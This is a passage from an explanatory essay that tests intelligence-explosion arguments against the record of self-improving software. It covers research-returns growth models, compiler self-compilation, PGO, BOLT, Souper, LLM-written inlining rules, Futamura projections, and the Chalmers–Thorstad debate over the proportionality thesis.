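Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If A measures the software's efficiency, doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much research. E is then proportional to A and, in suitable units, equal to it. Substituting A for E gives

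growth rate of A = A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If they are equal, it stays constant and growth is exponential. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the balance with the returns to research, r = λ/β, so growth accelerates when r is above one. (Ord uses the same letter for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β.)

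Economists can estimate r from historical data because it is also roughly the number of times the level of software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Multiplying the growth rate by A gives dA/dt = E^λ · A^(1 − β). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) integrates an equation of this form to show that A^β grows in proportion to the accumulated total of E^λ. If effort has been growing at a steady percentage, that total is roughly proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power λ, so A is roughly proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power λ/β, which is r. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r above one, with considerable uncertainty.

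*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) illustrates the accelerating case with the example values λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which make r about 1.39. A λ above one is generous, since it means that doubling the effort more than doubles the growth rate. With these values, each doubling of A takes 2^(−0.39), or about 76%, as long as the last. If the first took a year, all later doublings would fit into a little over three more years, provided that the exponents stayed the same and nothing else got in the way.

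Chan and colleagues say that progress fades when r is below one, but it doesn't stop. Take λ = 0.5 and β = 1, so that r = 0.5. Starting from A = 1, with time in years, the solution is A = (1 + t/2)². The growth rate falls from 100% a year at the start to about 17% after ten years, when the software has reached 36 times its original level, and to about 2% after a hundred, when it has reached 2,601 times. The software keeps doubling, though each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last. The time-limited compiler with k = 0.5, by contrast, never gets beyond twice its original speed.

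Logarithmic returns can level off or keep growing, depending on whether gains accumulate. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky describes an "intelligence fizzle", in which an AI puts an amount of work w into improving itself and gets back only log(w). Reinvesting that return gives log(w + log(w)), and so on. Each return replaces the previous one, so for w = 1,000, using natural logarithms, the return goes from 6.908 to 6.915 and then hardly changes. Felten instead assumed that a machine's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Each gain then adds to all the earlier ones, and after a long time T, intelligence has grown to roughly T log T, which is slow growth but has no ceiling.

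Felten's evidence for slow returns came from chess, where computers' ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. But the rating scale is logarithmic: every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a straight line in ratings is exponential growth in odds. Ord points out that intelligence has no agreed measure, which makes it hard to say what kind of growth an AI would show.

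The research model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) adds it and finds that the result depends on how easily extra research labour can replace experiments. If replacement is easy, an explosion still requires r to exceed one. In an intermediate case where labour and experiments carry equal weight, r has to exceed two. If labour is a poor substitute, experiments limit progress as the factory did for the simulated engineers, and even a very high λ isn't enough for an explosion. Discoveries would have to make later discoveries so much easier that a constant human workforce could produce an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

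### Hanson's objection to the word "recursion"

The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* that "recursion" could mean two things. If it meant accelerating growth, nobody yet knew whether faster researchers working on speed would produce it. If it meant a loop of causes, where each factor encourages the next, nobody knew whether the loop would make growth accelerate. Hanson also complained that Yudkowsky's model left out what even the simplest standard growth models include.

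Yudkowsky rejected both definitions. He used "adding a recursion" to mean replacing a process that follows y = F(t) with one that follows dy/dt = F(y), so that progress depends on what the process has already achieved rather than on elapsed time. He agreed that this needn't produce an explosion. If F is flat, the process can stall for a very long time, and he gave this as the reason self-optimizing compilers stop improving.

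He added that if F has diminishing returns, the recursive version would be slower than the original. That isn't generally true. If F is the square root, the original follows y = √t, while the recursive version, starting from y = 1, follows y = (1 + t/2)² and is always ahead. Software with r = 0.5 follows the same curve. This growth comes from a feedback loop and has no ceiling, but its percentage rate falls every year, which supports Hanson's point that a loop doesn't imply accelerating growth.

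Hanson replied that it was then an open question which AIs would have this kind of recursion. He also asked how Yudkowsky could have called Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, "not recursive enough" if recursion was something a process either had or lacked. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had made him only slightly better at inventing more tools, like a bond with a low coupon. He later returned to the windfall test and asked how much Intel's progress would change if its engineers had much more or much less computing power. That is a better question than whether Intel is recursive, because the answer is a matter of degree that someone could in principle measure.

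### Less work for the next improvement

In *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind defines recursive self-improvement by the work that each further improvement takes. A system must help build a successor that needs less work for another improvement of comparable size, or achieves a bigger one with the same work. This must continue along a chain of successors. Sunehag measures each improvement from the system that makes it, because a fixed target can become easier to reach without further improvements becoming any easier.

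The gain from compiling S depends on the starting compiler. C1 takes 10 minutes to turn S into a compiler that can compile S in 5 minutes. C2 can produce the same compiler in 5 minutes, so it reaches this fixed target in half the time. But the result is twice as fast as C1 and no faster than C2. To match C1's gain, C2 would have to produce a compiler that takes 2.5 minutes, and running C2 on S repeatedly will never do that. C2 only repeats C1's step more quickly, so self-compilation fails the criterion.

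Sunehag also gives an example that passes. A program has to find words in an unsorted list of all 16 four-digit combinations of 0 and 1. To find 0000, it separates the words that begin with 0 from those that begin with 1, then divides the first group by its second digit, and so on, keeping every group it makes. When it looks for 1000 next, it can start with the words that begin with 1. Each of four rounds makes two more words quick to find, and the rounds take 735, 598, 525 and 484 steps. If Sunehag undoes the first division made in a round, the next round takes as many steps as the one before it, which shows that the reduction comes from the program's own earlier work.

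The savings are 137, 73 and 41 steps. Every round adds the same two words, and the program stops after its fourth search, with eight of the 16 words quick to find. A system can therefore meet the criterion without compounding. More generally, Sunehag proves that the reductions must eventually run out if an improvement of a given size takes a whole number of steps, because each reduction then saves at least one step. A longer chain needs larger improvements or more outside information.

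Growth can also compound without meeting the criterion. The simulated engineers need the same 18 months of working time for every doubling, so no doubling takes less work than the last, but they finish that work in less and less calendar time. In the research model with β above zero and λ no greater than one, each doubling of A takes more work than the one before, yet growth accelerates whenever r is above one, because research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Sunehag likewise notes that AI progress can speed up while comparable improvements take more and more work.

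## Optimizers that gain from a second pass

The proof that C3 equals C2 assumes that the compiler's source code and settings stay the same and that the compiler never runs out of time. Several tools break one of these assumptions. Engineers have applied them to compilers that had already compiled themselves, and some of those compilers became noticeably faster, but none of the tools has produced compounding gains.

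### Learning from earlier runs

A program's source code doesn't show how people will use the program. A compiler, for instance, contains code that prints an error message when a programmer misspells a word. That code rarely runs, but an ordinary compiler may still place it in the middle of code that runs constantly. Profile-guided optimization, or PGO, supplies the missing information. Woerister (2020), in *Exploring PGO for the Rust compiler*, applied it to rustc, the compiler for the programming language Rust, in three steps:

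1. Build a version of rustc with extra code that counts how often each part of it runs.
2. Compile a range of typical programs with this version and save the counts, known as a profile.
3. Compile rustc again, this time using the profile as well as the source code.

The compiler can now place frequently run code together and move the rest elsewhere. This saves time because a processor keeps recently used instructions in a small, fast memory called the instruction cache, and has to wait whenever the next instruction isn't there.

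Profile-guided optimization (PGO) breaks the assumption that the compiler's input stays the same. An ordinary compiler turns source code S into F(S), but PGO also uses a profile D to produce F(S, D), and D contains facts that are not written in S.

Woerister found that PGO reduced the number of instructions rustc executed by about 5%, and cut build times by 10–16% for nearly all the real programs he tested. He thought that better use of the instruction cache might explain the difference, and warned that all the timings came from one machine. Reports for other compilers cover a similar range. GCC's manual, which a user quotes in *Vanilla GCC 9 slower than Ubuntu GCC 9*, gives a speedup of about 7%, measured on the much older GCC 3.3. The LLVM project, which develops the C and C++ compiler Clang, says users have reported 20% less compile time. Phoronix's *LLVM Now Using PGO For Building x86_64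 Windows Release Binaries* reports a 22% improvement in Clang's build time when the project began using PGO for its Windows releases.

Repeating the three steps with the faster rustc should gain nothing. The counts depend on the source code and the programs that rustc compiles, not on rustc's speed. A new profile of the same work would therefore match D, apart from measurement noise. F(S, D) would then be the same compiler again, so PGO has a fixed point too.

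Further gains require better data. The developers of rustc found some in 2022, as one of them describes in *Speeding up the Rust compiler without changing its code* (2022). The compiler uses LLVM to generate machine code, and the developers had been profiling LLVM on a single library. Profiling it on a wider set of real programs reduced the instruction count by an average of 2.48%. Most of the later corrections brought less:

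| Change to the profile | Average reduction in instructions |
|---|---|
| Profile LLVM on more programs | 2.48% |
| Update the programs used to profile rustc | 0.75% |
| Stop LLVM's profile files overwriting each other | 0.63% |
| Add kinds of program that rustc's profile had missed | 0.51% |
| Stop rustc's profile files overwriting each other | 0.34% |

The 0.75% figure overstates the gain, because the developers were now profiling rustc on some of the same programs they used to measure it. In every case, a person noticed that the profile was incomplete or inaccurate. The faster compiler saved that person some waiting but didn't help find the next problem.

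### Profiling the optimized program

Profiling optimized machine code can uncover details that a source-level profile misses. For example, compilers often replace a function call with a copy of the function's instructions, which is called inlining. If a compiler copies one function into twenty places, a branch might be taken often in one copy and never in another, while the source-level profile may show only that the branch is taken often overall.

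BOLT, a tool that began at Facebook, profiles the finished machine code and then rearranges it, making a second optimization pass over the compiler's output. LLVM's *Optimizing Clang* gives build times for Clang 7 on a 48-core machine. The first optimized version combines PGO with link-time optimization (LTO), which lets a compiler optimize across a program's separate files.

| Version of Clang | Time to build Clang | Time to build the MySQL database server |
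|---|---|---|
| Without PGO or LTO | 253 seconds | (not given) |
| With PGO and LTO | 203 seconds | 136 seconds |
| With PGO, LTO and BOLT | 180 seconds | 126 seconds |

BOLT barely changed the number of executed instructions, but instruction-cache misses fell from 22 to 15 per thousand instructions. The gain was smaller for building MySQL, partly because BOLT's profile came from building Clang. Adding a profile from MySQL reduced the MySQL build time only to 125 seconds. LLVM's slides (2025) report a similar result for Clang 20, where a broader set of profiles added less than 2%.

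*BOLT* (2018) reports that the tool made Clang 15% faster on top of PGO and LTO, and GCC 7.45% faster on top of PGO. That version of GCC had already been through a bootstrap with profile feedback, so the further speedup shows that its fixed point was not the fastest possible GCC.

Each extra pass also makes the build longer. PGO nearly tripled rustc's build time in Woerister's tests, and BOLT later added 15 to 20 minutes. According to the 2022 account of rustc, the developer also tried profiling LLVM a second time after the first round of PGO. He dropped the idea because some trials showed good gains and others none, and the extra profile required another rebuild.

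### Searching for better instructions

A superoptimizer searches for a more efficient sequence of instructions that does the same work, rather than relying only on rules that programmers have written. Christopher Fraser described the essential method in 1979, and Massalin introduced the name in 1987 because ordinary optimizers produce code that is far from optimal. Massalin's program tried sequences of instructions and tested each one against the original. It found, for example, a way to work out whether a number is negative, zero or positive in four instructions without any jumps. Testing can miss an input on which two sequences differ, so the program's results needed further checking.

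Trying every sequence soon becomes impractical. With 50 choices for each instruction, there are 50⁴ = 6.25 million sequences of four instructions, but about 10¹⁷ sequences of ten.

*Souper* (Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues, 2017) uses a more selective search and can prove that its replacements are correct. It takes a small calculation from a program and uses a solver, a program for solving problems in formal logic, to find one that needs less computation and gives the same result on every input. Suppose a program takes a number from 0 to 31, adds 1 and checks whether the result is above 32. The result is never above 32, so Souper replaces the check with "false".

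Souper often reaches its time limit before the solver finishes, so the assumption of unlimited time does not hold. In principle, a faster copy could find more optimizations, like the time-limited compiler whose total gain stopped at 25%.

The actual results on a compiler were less encouraging. When Sasnauskas and colleagues used Souper to compile LLVM and Clang, it found about 7,900 different optimizations and applied them 85,000 times. The Clang program shrank by 4.4%, from 67.2 to 64.3 megabytes, but ran 2% slower. The researchers suspected an unlucky interaction with LLVM's other optimizations but hadn't found the cause. Much of the saving came from removing internal checks that could never fail. With those checks already turned off, Souper saved only about 0.6 megabytes.

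The optimized compiler also failed 92 of about 17,000 tests. Sasnauskas and colleagues attributed the failures to code in LLVM and Clang whose behaviour C++ leaves undefined, but they hadn't confirmed this for every failure. If Souper caused any of them, its output violated the correctness assumption as well.

A second run of Souper on the same code was much faster but found no new optimizations. The first compilation with Souper took 88 minutes, versus 13 without it. A repeat took 14 minutes because Souper had saved the solver's answers, including its failures. Someone would have to make Souper retry those failures to turn the extra speed into further optimizations. Even then, a faster Clang would help little, since the slow part of the search is the solver, a separate program.

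Some of Souper's discoveries have nevertheless reached ordinary compilers. LLVM's developers wrote several into their source code by hand, and Sasnauskas and colleagues added 40 to Microsoft's Visual C++ compiler. Those 40 additions made the core of Windows about 0.1% smaller. Chiang's claim that human programmers made all the improvements to compilers is therefore too strong, although people chose which discoveries to use and wrote the general rules. Each rule they add to a compiler leaves fewer improvements for Souper to find.

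Improvements can also interfere with each other. On a standard set of 12 test programs, Souper increased the total code size by about 2 kilobytes, because its changes led LLVM to make different inlining decisions. With inlining turned off, Souper made all 12 programs smaller.

### Inlining rules written by a language model

Choosing which functions to inline is difficult because each choice affects the others. Finding the best combination is NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough for every large program. LLVM relies on 2,115 lines of handwritten rules. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write replacements.

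The model proposes a rule as ordinary C++ code with some adjustable numbers. Magellan inserts the rule into LLVM's source code, rebuilds the compiler and measures how well the new compiler does on a large program. A separate tool adjusts the numbers, and the model uses the results in its next attempt. Inserting new rules into the source code breaks the assumption that S stays the same.

In a day and a half, Magellan produced a rule that made a Google search application 5.23% smaller than LLVM's own rules did. The rule was only 143 lines long, but it had to consider only size, while LLVM's rules also account for speed. On more than ten other programs, the average reduction was 8.79%, only slightly more than the 8.52% from a neural network that Google was already using for inlining.

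Speed was harder to improve. Chen and colleagues used Clang as the test program, built with PGO and a form of LTO, and started with a rule that never inlined anything. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on this but got stuck at a rule that left Clang 2.4% slower than LLVM's rules did. A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, began from the same starting point and matched LLVM's rules only after 100 rounds, which took about a week. When the researchers then gave Gemini 3 Pro the older model's best rule to start from, it found one that made Clang 0.61% faster than LLVM's rules did.

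The first two searches had stopped improving even though a better rule existed. It helped to keep an earlier result and build on it, which self-compilation never does.

But a faster Clang barely helps Magellan find better rules. If a week-long search consisted entirely of running Clang, a 0.61% speedup would save about one hour. Magellan also doesn't speed up the model that generates the rules, unlike an AI system that writes faster code for the chips it runs on.

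### Specializing a specializer

Program specialization allows several useful rounds of self-application. A specializer, also called a partial evaluator, takes a program and part of its input, and does in advance all the work that depends only on that part. For example, a program might take two numbers, n and x, and multiply n copies of x together in a loop. If n is always 3, a specializer can replace the program with x · x · x, which needs no loop or counter.

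Let mix be a specializer, p a program with two inputs, and a the first input. Then mix(p, a) is a new program that takes the second input, b, and gives the same answer as p(a, b). In 1971, the computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura considered the case where p is an interpreter, like the one Hart and Levin used for LISP. The two inputs of this interpreter, int, are a source program and that program's data.

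1. mix(int, source) is a program that takes the data and gives the same answer as the interpreter would. The specializer has already read the source program, so the result is a compiled version of it.
2. mix(mix, int) is a program that takes any source program and gives mix(int, source), which is the compiled version. It is therefore a compiler.
3. mix(mix, mix) is a program that takes any interpreter and gives mix(mix, int), which is a compiler for that interpreter's language. It is a compiler generator, usually called cogen.

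Programmers call these the three Futamura projections. A further round applies cogen to mix. By the definition of cogen, cogen(p) = mix(mix, p) for any program p, so cogen(mix) = mix(mix, mix), which is cogen again. As with C2, the proof requires a deterministic specializer, and the result is an identical copy.

Neil Jones, Peter Sestoft and Harald Søndergaard built the first specializer that could usefully specialize itself, at the University of Copenhagen in the mid-1980s. Such a specializer offers two ways to produce each result:

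| Result | First way | Second way |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled program | mix(int, source) | compiler(source) |
| Compiler | mix(mix, int) | cogen(int) |
| Compiler generator | mix(mix, mix) | cogen(mix) |

In a 1993 textbook, Jones, Carsten Gomard and Sestoft reported that the second way was often about ten times as fast as the first in all three cases. These speedups don't multiply into a thousandfold gain, because each applies to a different task. In each row, both ways produce exactly the same program, so using the compiler in the first row makes compilation faster but doesn't make the compiled program run faster.

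The process lasts for three rounds because it has only three inputs to fix in advance, one per round: first the source program, then the interpreter, and finally the specializer itself.

Valentin Turchin's supercompilation is related to specialization but more powerful. A supercompiler follows a program through its possible steps without knowing all the input, then writes a new program based on those steps. For example, it can combine a step that doubles every number in a list with one that adds the results, so that the new program goes through the list once and never stores the doubled numbers. Some programs have endless possible steps, so the supercompiler needs rules for when to treat similar situations as the same and stop. Those rules limit which optimizations it can find, and they stay the same when it processes its own code.

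### The figures of 20%, 3% and zero

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes a program that optimizes source code for speed, including its own. The first pass improves it "perhaps by 20%", the second by 3%, and after a few more passes the improvement reaches zero. He uses this to illustrate how a process with positive feedback can settle into a state it can't leave.

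These figures don't appear to be measurements. The passage doesn't name a compiler, a computer or a test program, and the word "perhaps" suggests that the figures are illustrative. The passage cites Francis Heylighen's *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), which is unlikely to contain a compiler benchmark because it is a philosophical critique of David Chalmers's discussion of superhuman AI. Heylighen argues that intelligence needs rich contact with the outside world, so superhuman intelligence could emerge only from a network of people, computers and other technologies.

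For an ordinary compiler, the second figure should be exactly zero, because C3 is identical to C2. A second gain of about 3% would make sense for a compiler with a time limit. In Yudkowsky's example, the second round raises the speed from 1.2 to 1.24, a gain of 3.3%. The match may be a coincidence. Yampolskiy cites Yudkowsky elsewhere in the paper but not for these numbers.

An optimizer could also gain from a second application if it worked on its own output instead of going back to S. Sasnauskas and colleagues point out that LLVM applies its optimizations in a fixed order rather than repeating them until nothing changes, so it misses some that it is able to perform. Another pass over the result might catch a few of these. Supercompilers, which Yampolskiy gives as his example, can work this way if their output is in the same language as their input. But any such gain would come from processing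 the code again, and it would be just as large if the optimizer had not become faster.

The first reduction in Clang's measured build times happens to be a similar size. PGO and LTO reduced the time by 20%, and BOLT then reduced it by a further 11%. But people had to develop a different tool for the second gain, so this isn't a case of one optimizer improving itself twice.

### Why no compiler can be perfect

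A compiler's fixed point can't be the point where optimization is complete, because a perfect optimizing compiler is impossible. Suppose a compiler always produced the smallest machine code that behaves the same as the source program, including whether it ever stops. If a program takes no input, prints nothing and runs forever, its smallest equivalent is a single instruction that jumps back to itself. If such a program stops instead, the compiler must produce something else. The compiler's output would therefore show whether any such program stops, which no algorithm can determine in every case.

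Anyone with this compiler could therefore look at the compiled code to find out whether such a program ever stops. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer this question correctly in every case, so the perfect compiler can't exist. The same argument works for speed. The fastest equivalent of a program that eventually stops without printing anything is one that stops immediately, so a compiler that always found the fastest code would also reveal which programs stop.

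It follows that every correct compiler can be improved. For at least one program, P, a smaller version exists than the one the compiler produces. A programmer could add a rule that recognizes P and outputs the smaller version. The new compiler would then produce smaller code for P and the same code for every other program. The same reasoning applies to the new compiler, so it can be improved too. Computer scientists call this the full employment theorem for compiler writers, because their work can never be finished.

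Compilers therefore stop improving themselves because their particular method can produce no further gains, even if better optimizations exist. Magellan's first searches likewise stopped while a better inlining rule was still available.

The theorem doesn't show that a different method would keep making large gains. Adding a special rule for P makes a compiler better, but almost no one would notice the difference. Infinitely many such improvements can add up to a finite benefit, as they do for the time-limited compiler. The theorem also allows a compiler to produce the best possible code for some programs, perhaps even for itself, though no general procedure could confirm this in every case. It applies equally to an AI that optimizes programs, which could always become at least slightly better but never perfect.

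## The reply that better design can feed on itself

A better compiler always exists, but an ordinary compiler has no way to look for it. People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that an AI could look for a better version of itself. Their reply has five steps:

1. A compiler may not change what a program computes.
2. A designer may. It can replace a program with one that gives better results.
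3. If a designer redesigns itself, the results that get better can include its designs.
4. A better designer can find designs that the earlier one couldn't.
5. The second round of redesign therefore need not repeat the first.

The proof that C3 equals C2 doesn't cover such a designer, but a second round that differs from the first can still achieve very little.

### Faster steps, fewer steps and better results

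Suppose a program has to put a million names in alphabetical order. A simple method finds the earliest name in the list, moves it to the front, and repeats this with the remaining names until the list is sorted. Looking through up to a million names a million times takes about 10¹² steps. (The exact count is about half that, because the list of remaining names shrinks.) At a billion steps a second, a computer needs about 17 minutes to perform 10¹² steps.

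An optimizing compiler can make each step faster. If it doubles the program's speed, the sort takes about 8 minutes, but a list twice as long still takes four times as long. Compilers occasionally remove a loop altogether. Some, for example, replace a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to n with the formula n(n + 1)/2. But the programmer can expect a sort to speed up by only a constant factor.

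Merge sort instead splits the list in half, splits the halves in half, and continues until every piece is a single name. Then it merges the pieces in pairs, keeping each merged piece in order. A million names need about 20 rounds of splitting and 20 rounds of merging. Each round of merging handles every name once, so the sort takes about 2 × 10⁷ steps. The same computer finishes in 0.02 seconds, about 50,000 times faster.

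Both methods return the same list, so a compiler could switch from one to the other without breaking its rule about input-output behaviour. But it would have to recognize that a piece of code is a sort, which programmers can write in many ways, and somebody would first have to add merge sort to the compiler.

A designer can also change the result, which a compiler is never allowed to do. If people sort the list only to look somebody up, the designer might replace the sort with a search that also finds misspelled names.

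| Change | In the name program | In a compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Same algorithm, run faster | Each step takes half as long | C2 does what C1 does in half the time |
| Better algorithm, same results | Merge sort replaces the simple method | A quicker analysis leads to the same machine code |
| Better results | The search finds misspelled names | New optimizations produce faster machine code |

The lower two rows are improvements in design quality, or how good a system's methods are rather than how fast it executes them. These improvements can still affect speed, as merge sort does. When a program has a time limit, a better algorithm can improve its results, just as extra speed can.

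### How much better compilers and better algorithms have gained

In 1998, the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated how quickly advances in compiler optimization make programs faster. He supposed that optimization makes a typical program four times as fast and that researchers had worked on it for about 36 years. That is two doublings in 36 years, so by his estimate these advances double the speed of programs every 18 years, which is about 4% a year. The estimate is called Proebsting's law, as a joke about Moore's law.

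In *On Proebsting's Law*, Scott (2001) ran the test that Proebsting had suggested, comparing standard programs with optimization turned on and off. With optimization, programs that work mainly with whole numbers ran 3.3 times as fast, and scientific programs ran 8.1 times as fast. Over 45 years of research, those gains come to about 2.8% and 4.9% a year, compared with Scott's figure of 60% a year for hardware. GCC, one of the whole-number programs, ran 2.8 times as fast when optimized by another company's compiler. This gives a rough idea of how much faster C2 would run than C1 if C0 didn't optimize at all.

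Lopes and Regehr (2018), in *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers*, reject this kind of test because "unoptimized" has no objective meaning. In Scott's test, for example, the whole-number compiler still tidied up its machine code with optimization turned off, which made the gain look smaller. For the scientific programs, the optimized and unoptimized versions came from different compilers, so the figure of 8.1 partly reflects the difference between those compilers. Lopes and Regehr suspect that even 4% a year is too high.

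A fairer test runs an old and a new version of the same compiler on the same machine. The 2022 blog post *On Proebsting's Law*, which shares its title with Scott's paper, compared two versions of LLVM released about ten years apart. The newer version produced code that was 10–20% faster, but took about twice as long to compile it. The blogger suggested changing the law to a doubling every 50 years, but warned that the test was unscientific and used a single library that its programmers had already tuned by hand. *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* (2025) found a larger gain for GCC. Between versions 5 and 14, over nine years, the running time of one artificial test program fell by about 27%, and compile time rose by 42%.

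| Test | Comparison | Speedup | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott, whole-number programs | Optimization off and on | 3.3 times | 26 |
| Scott, scientific programs | Optimization off and on | 8.1 times | 15 |
| *On Proebsting's Law* | LLVM 2.7 and LLVM 11 | 1.1 to 1.2 times | 40 to 76 |
| *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* | GCC 5 and GCC 14 | 1.37 times | 20 |

(The last column follows from the speedup and the number of years, with 45 years for both of Scott's rows.)

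Nobody has a precise figure, but all of these gains come slowly. They also make compilation slower. GCC's developers build each version with itself, so GCC 14 should benefit from its own better code. But it takes longer than GCC 5 to compile the same program, because the added optimizations take more time than the better code saves.

At Proebsting's rate, compilers would need about 280 years to speed up the simple sort as much as merge sort does.

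Numerical software offers more examples. To calculate how heat spreads through a solid block, engineers can divide it into a grid of 64 × 64 × 64 points and solve one equation for each point. A standard form of elimination, the method pupils learn for solving two equations at once, takes roughly 64⁷ steps, or 4 trillion. The multigrid method first solves the problem on a coarse grid and uses the answer to correct the solutions on finer ones. The number of steps it takes is proportional to the number of points, 64³. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 17 million (64⁴) times fewer steps than elimination. The real advantage is smaller because multigrid takes many steps per point.

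In an online discussion of self-improving AI, one commenter used gains of this sort to object to the eightfold figure for scientific programs. Recompiling a decades-old program might make it eight times as fast, the commenter argued, but a modern program for the same problem would more likely be a thousand times as fast. The commenter cited the 2004 SCaLeS Report on scientific computing, which has a graph for simulations of electrically conducting fluids. An AI that could choose its own algorithms might make gains of that kind, which a compiler can't. But mathematicians found these algorithms, and the faster simulations did not then produce better ones.

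### A series of better designers

The reply depends on each improved designer producing another. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) examines this requirement by turning Good's reasoning into an induction, a proof that each member of a series leads to the next. He assumes for the sake of argument that intelligence can be measured. He doesn't count speed alone as greater intelligence, so by his standard C2 would be no more intelligent than C1.

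Let AI₁ be the first system more intelligent than any human, and let AI₀ be its creator. AI₁ exceeds AI₀ by some ratio δ, say 1.1. Each later system is the work of the one before it and exceeds its creator by at least the same ratio. The induction has three premises:

1. If a system more intelligent than any human exists, then AI₁ exists.
2. If AIₙ exists, it will create AIₙ₊₁, unless something keeps it from using its abilities.
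3. If the series goes on without end, it eventually produces a system far more intelligent than any human.

The premise about AI₁ is true by definition. The premise about the endless series is arithmetic, since 49 increases of 10% multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold. The remaining premise, that each system creates the next, relies on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this thesis the argument's "most crucial assumption".

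He also gives a version that doesn't mention intelligence. Let G(x) be how much of some ability the system x has, such as the ability to program, and let G′(x) be the highest G of any system that x can create. The ability amplifies itself if two conditions hold:

- The starting system can create something better than itself, so G′(x) > G(x).
- If a has more of the ability than b, the best system a can create is better than the best b can create by at least the same ratio, so G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

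Suppose people are at level 1 and create AI₁ at level 1.1. AI₁ is 1.1 times as able as people, so the best system it can create is at least 1.1 times as good as the best system people can create. That puts AI₂ at 1.21 or higher, AI₃ at 1.331 or higher, and so on.

If G is code quality, an ordinary compiler fails the first condition, because compiling S produces a compiler with the same G. A designer that can improve on itself passes the first condition but may fail the second. In Chalmers's example, a 10% increase leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … is about 1.21, so the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Each designer finds a design that its predecessor couldn't, and no round repeats an earlier one. All five steps of the reply are true of this series, even though its gains converge.

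In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his answer to 26 commentaries, Chalmers repeats a parody from a teacher who had heard him speak. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, but a teacher who is 10% better doesn't obviously produce teachers who are 10% better. Chalmers suggests that the limits of the human brain would eventually bring diminishing returns. Someone who accepts Good's argument but rejects the parody has to explain why designing AI is different.

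Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality is Alan Turing. He argues that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. He also argues that designers can notice a promising design some way off and move straight to it, as programmers do when they replace the simple sort with merge sort. They therefore needn't rely on small improvements, which could leave them stuck.

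The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because every system in the series must exceed the last by at least δ. That is correct, but the objection then applies to his premise that each system creates the next. If the increases shrink below δ, the series has no next member and the premise is false. Chalmers accepts that this premise is open to question and says he has no decisive argument that intelligence can rise so far.

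McDermott also offered a more technical argument based on NP-complete problems, a large family of problems that probably have no method that is fast in every case. He concluded that no method for improving AI could be extended without limit. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who wrote a survey of the debate, answered that his argument required each improved program to quickly solve every such problem up to a certain size, while an explosion requires only a program that far outperforms people. According to Muehlhauser, McDermott agreed.

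### Ideas that get harder to find

Chalmers was disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. Thorstad (2024) later did so in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He objects that the Turing example shows the thesis holding when computing was new and easy discoveries were still available, but a series of redesigns needs it to hold long afterwards. Thorstad also thinks that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything.

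Both criticisms are sound, and they leave the thesis with very little evidence. Thorstad also argues that the growth it predicts is unlikely. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Research productivity in computer chips also fell, by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, and the industry had to greatly increase its research to sustain Moore's law. Thorstad thinks that AI researchers would face the same problem, because it comes from the subject rather than from the people who study it.

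But progress doesn't have to slow when research productivity falls. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, they doubled about 21 times over this period while research effort grew 18-fold. On average, each doubling required only about 14% more research than the one before. If chips had been doing the research themselves, progress would have accelerated as long as each doubling raised their research ability by more than 14%.

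Thorstad doubts that ability keeps up with hardware. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. But the reply requires only a 14% gain in ability per doubling, which compounds to about a thirtyfold increase over the roughly 25 doublings in that period. He also cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. If research ability also grew by a fixed amount with every doubling, the percentage gain would eventually fall below 14%. That would be a serious problem for the reply, but it isn't clear how scores on these tasks translate into research ability, especially in chess, where ratings use a logarithmic scale.

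Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that if AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and accelerate progress in AI software. In the research model, this means that r is above one. Thorstad's drug and chip figures can't show whether it is, because they describe research by people, whose numbers and abilities don't rise automatically with each discovery.

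Thorstad's criticism of another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, is harder to answer. Bostrom's 2014 model divides the effort that goes into improving a system by the system's "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence:

rate of improvement = effort / recalcitrance

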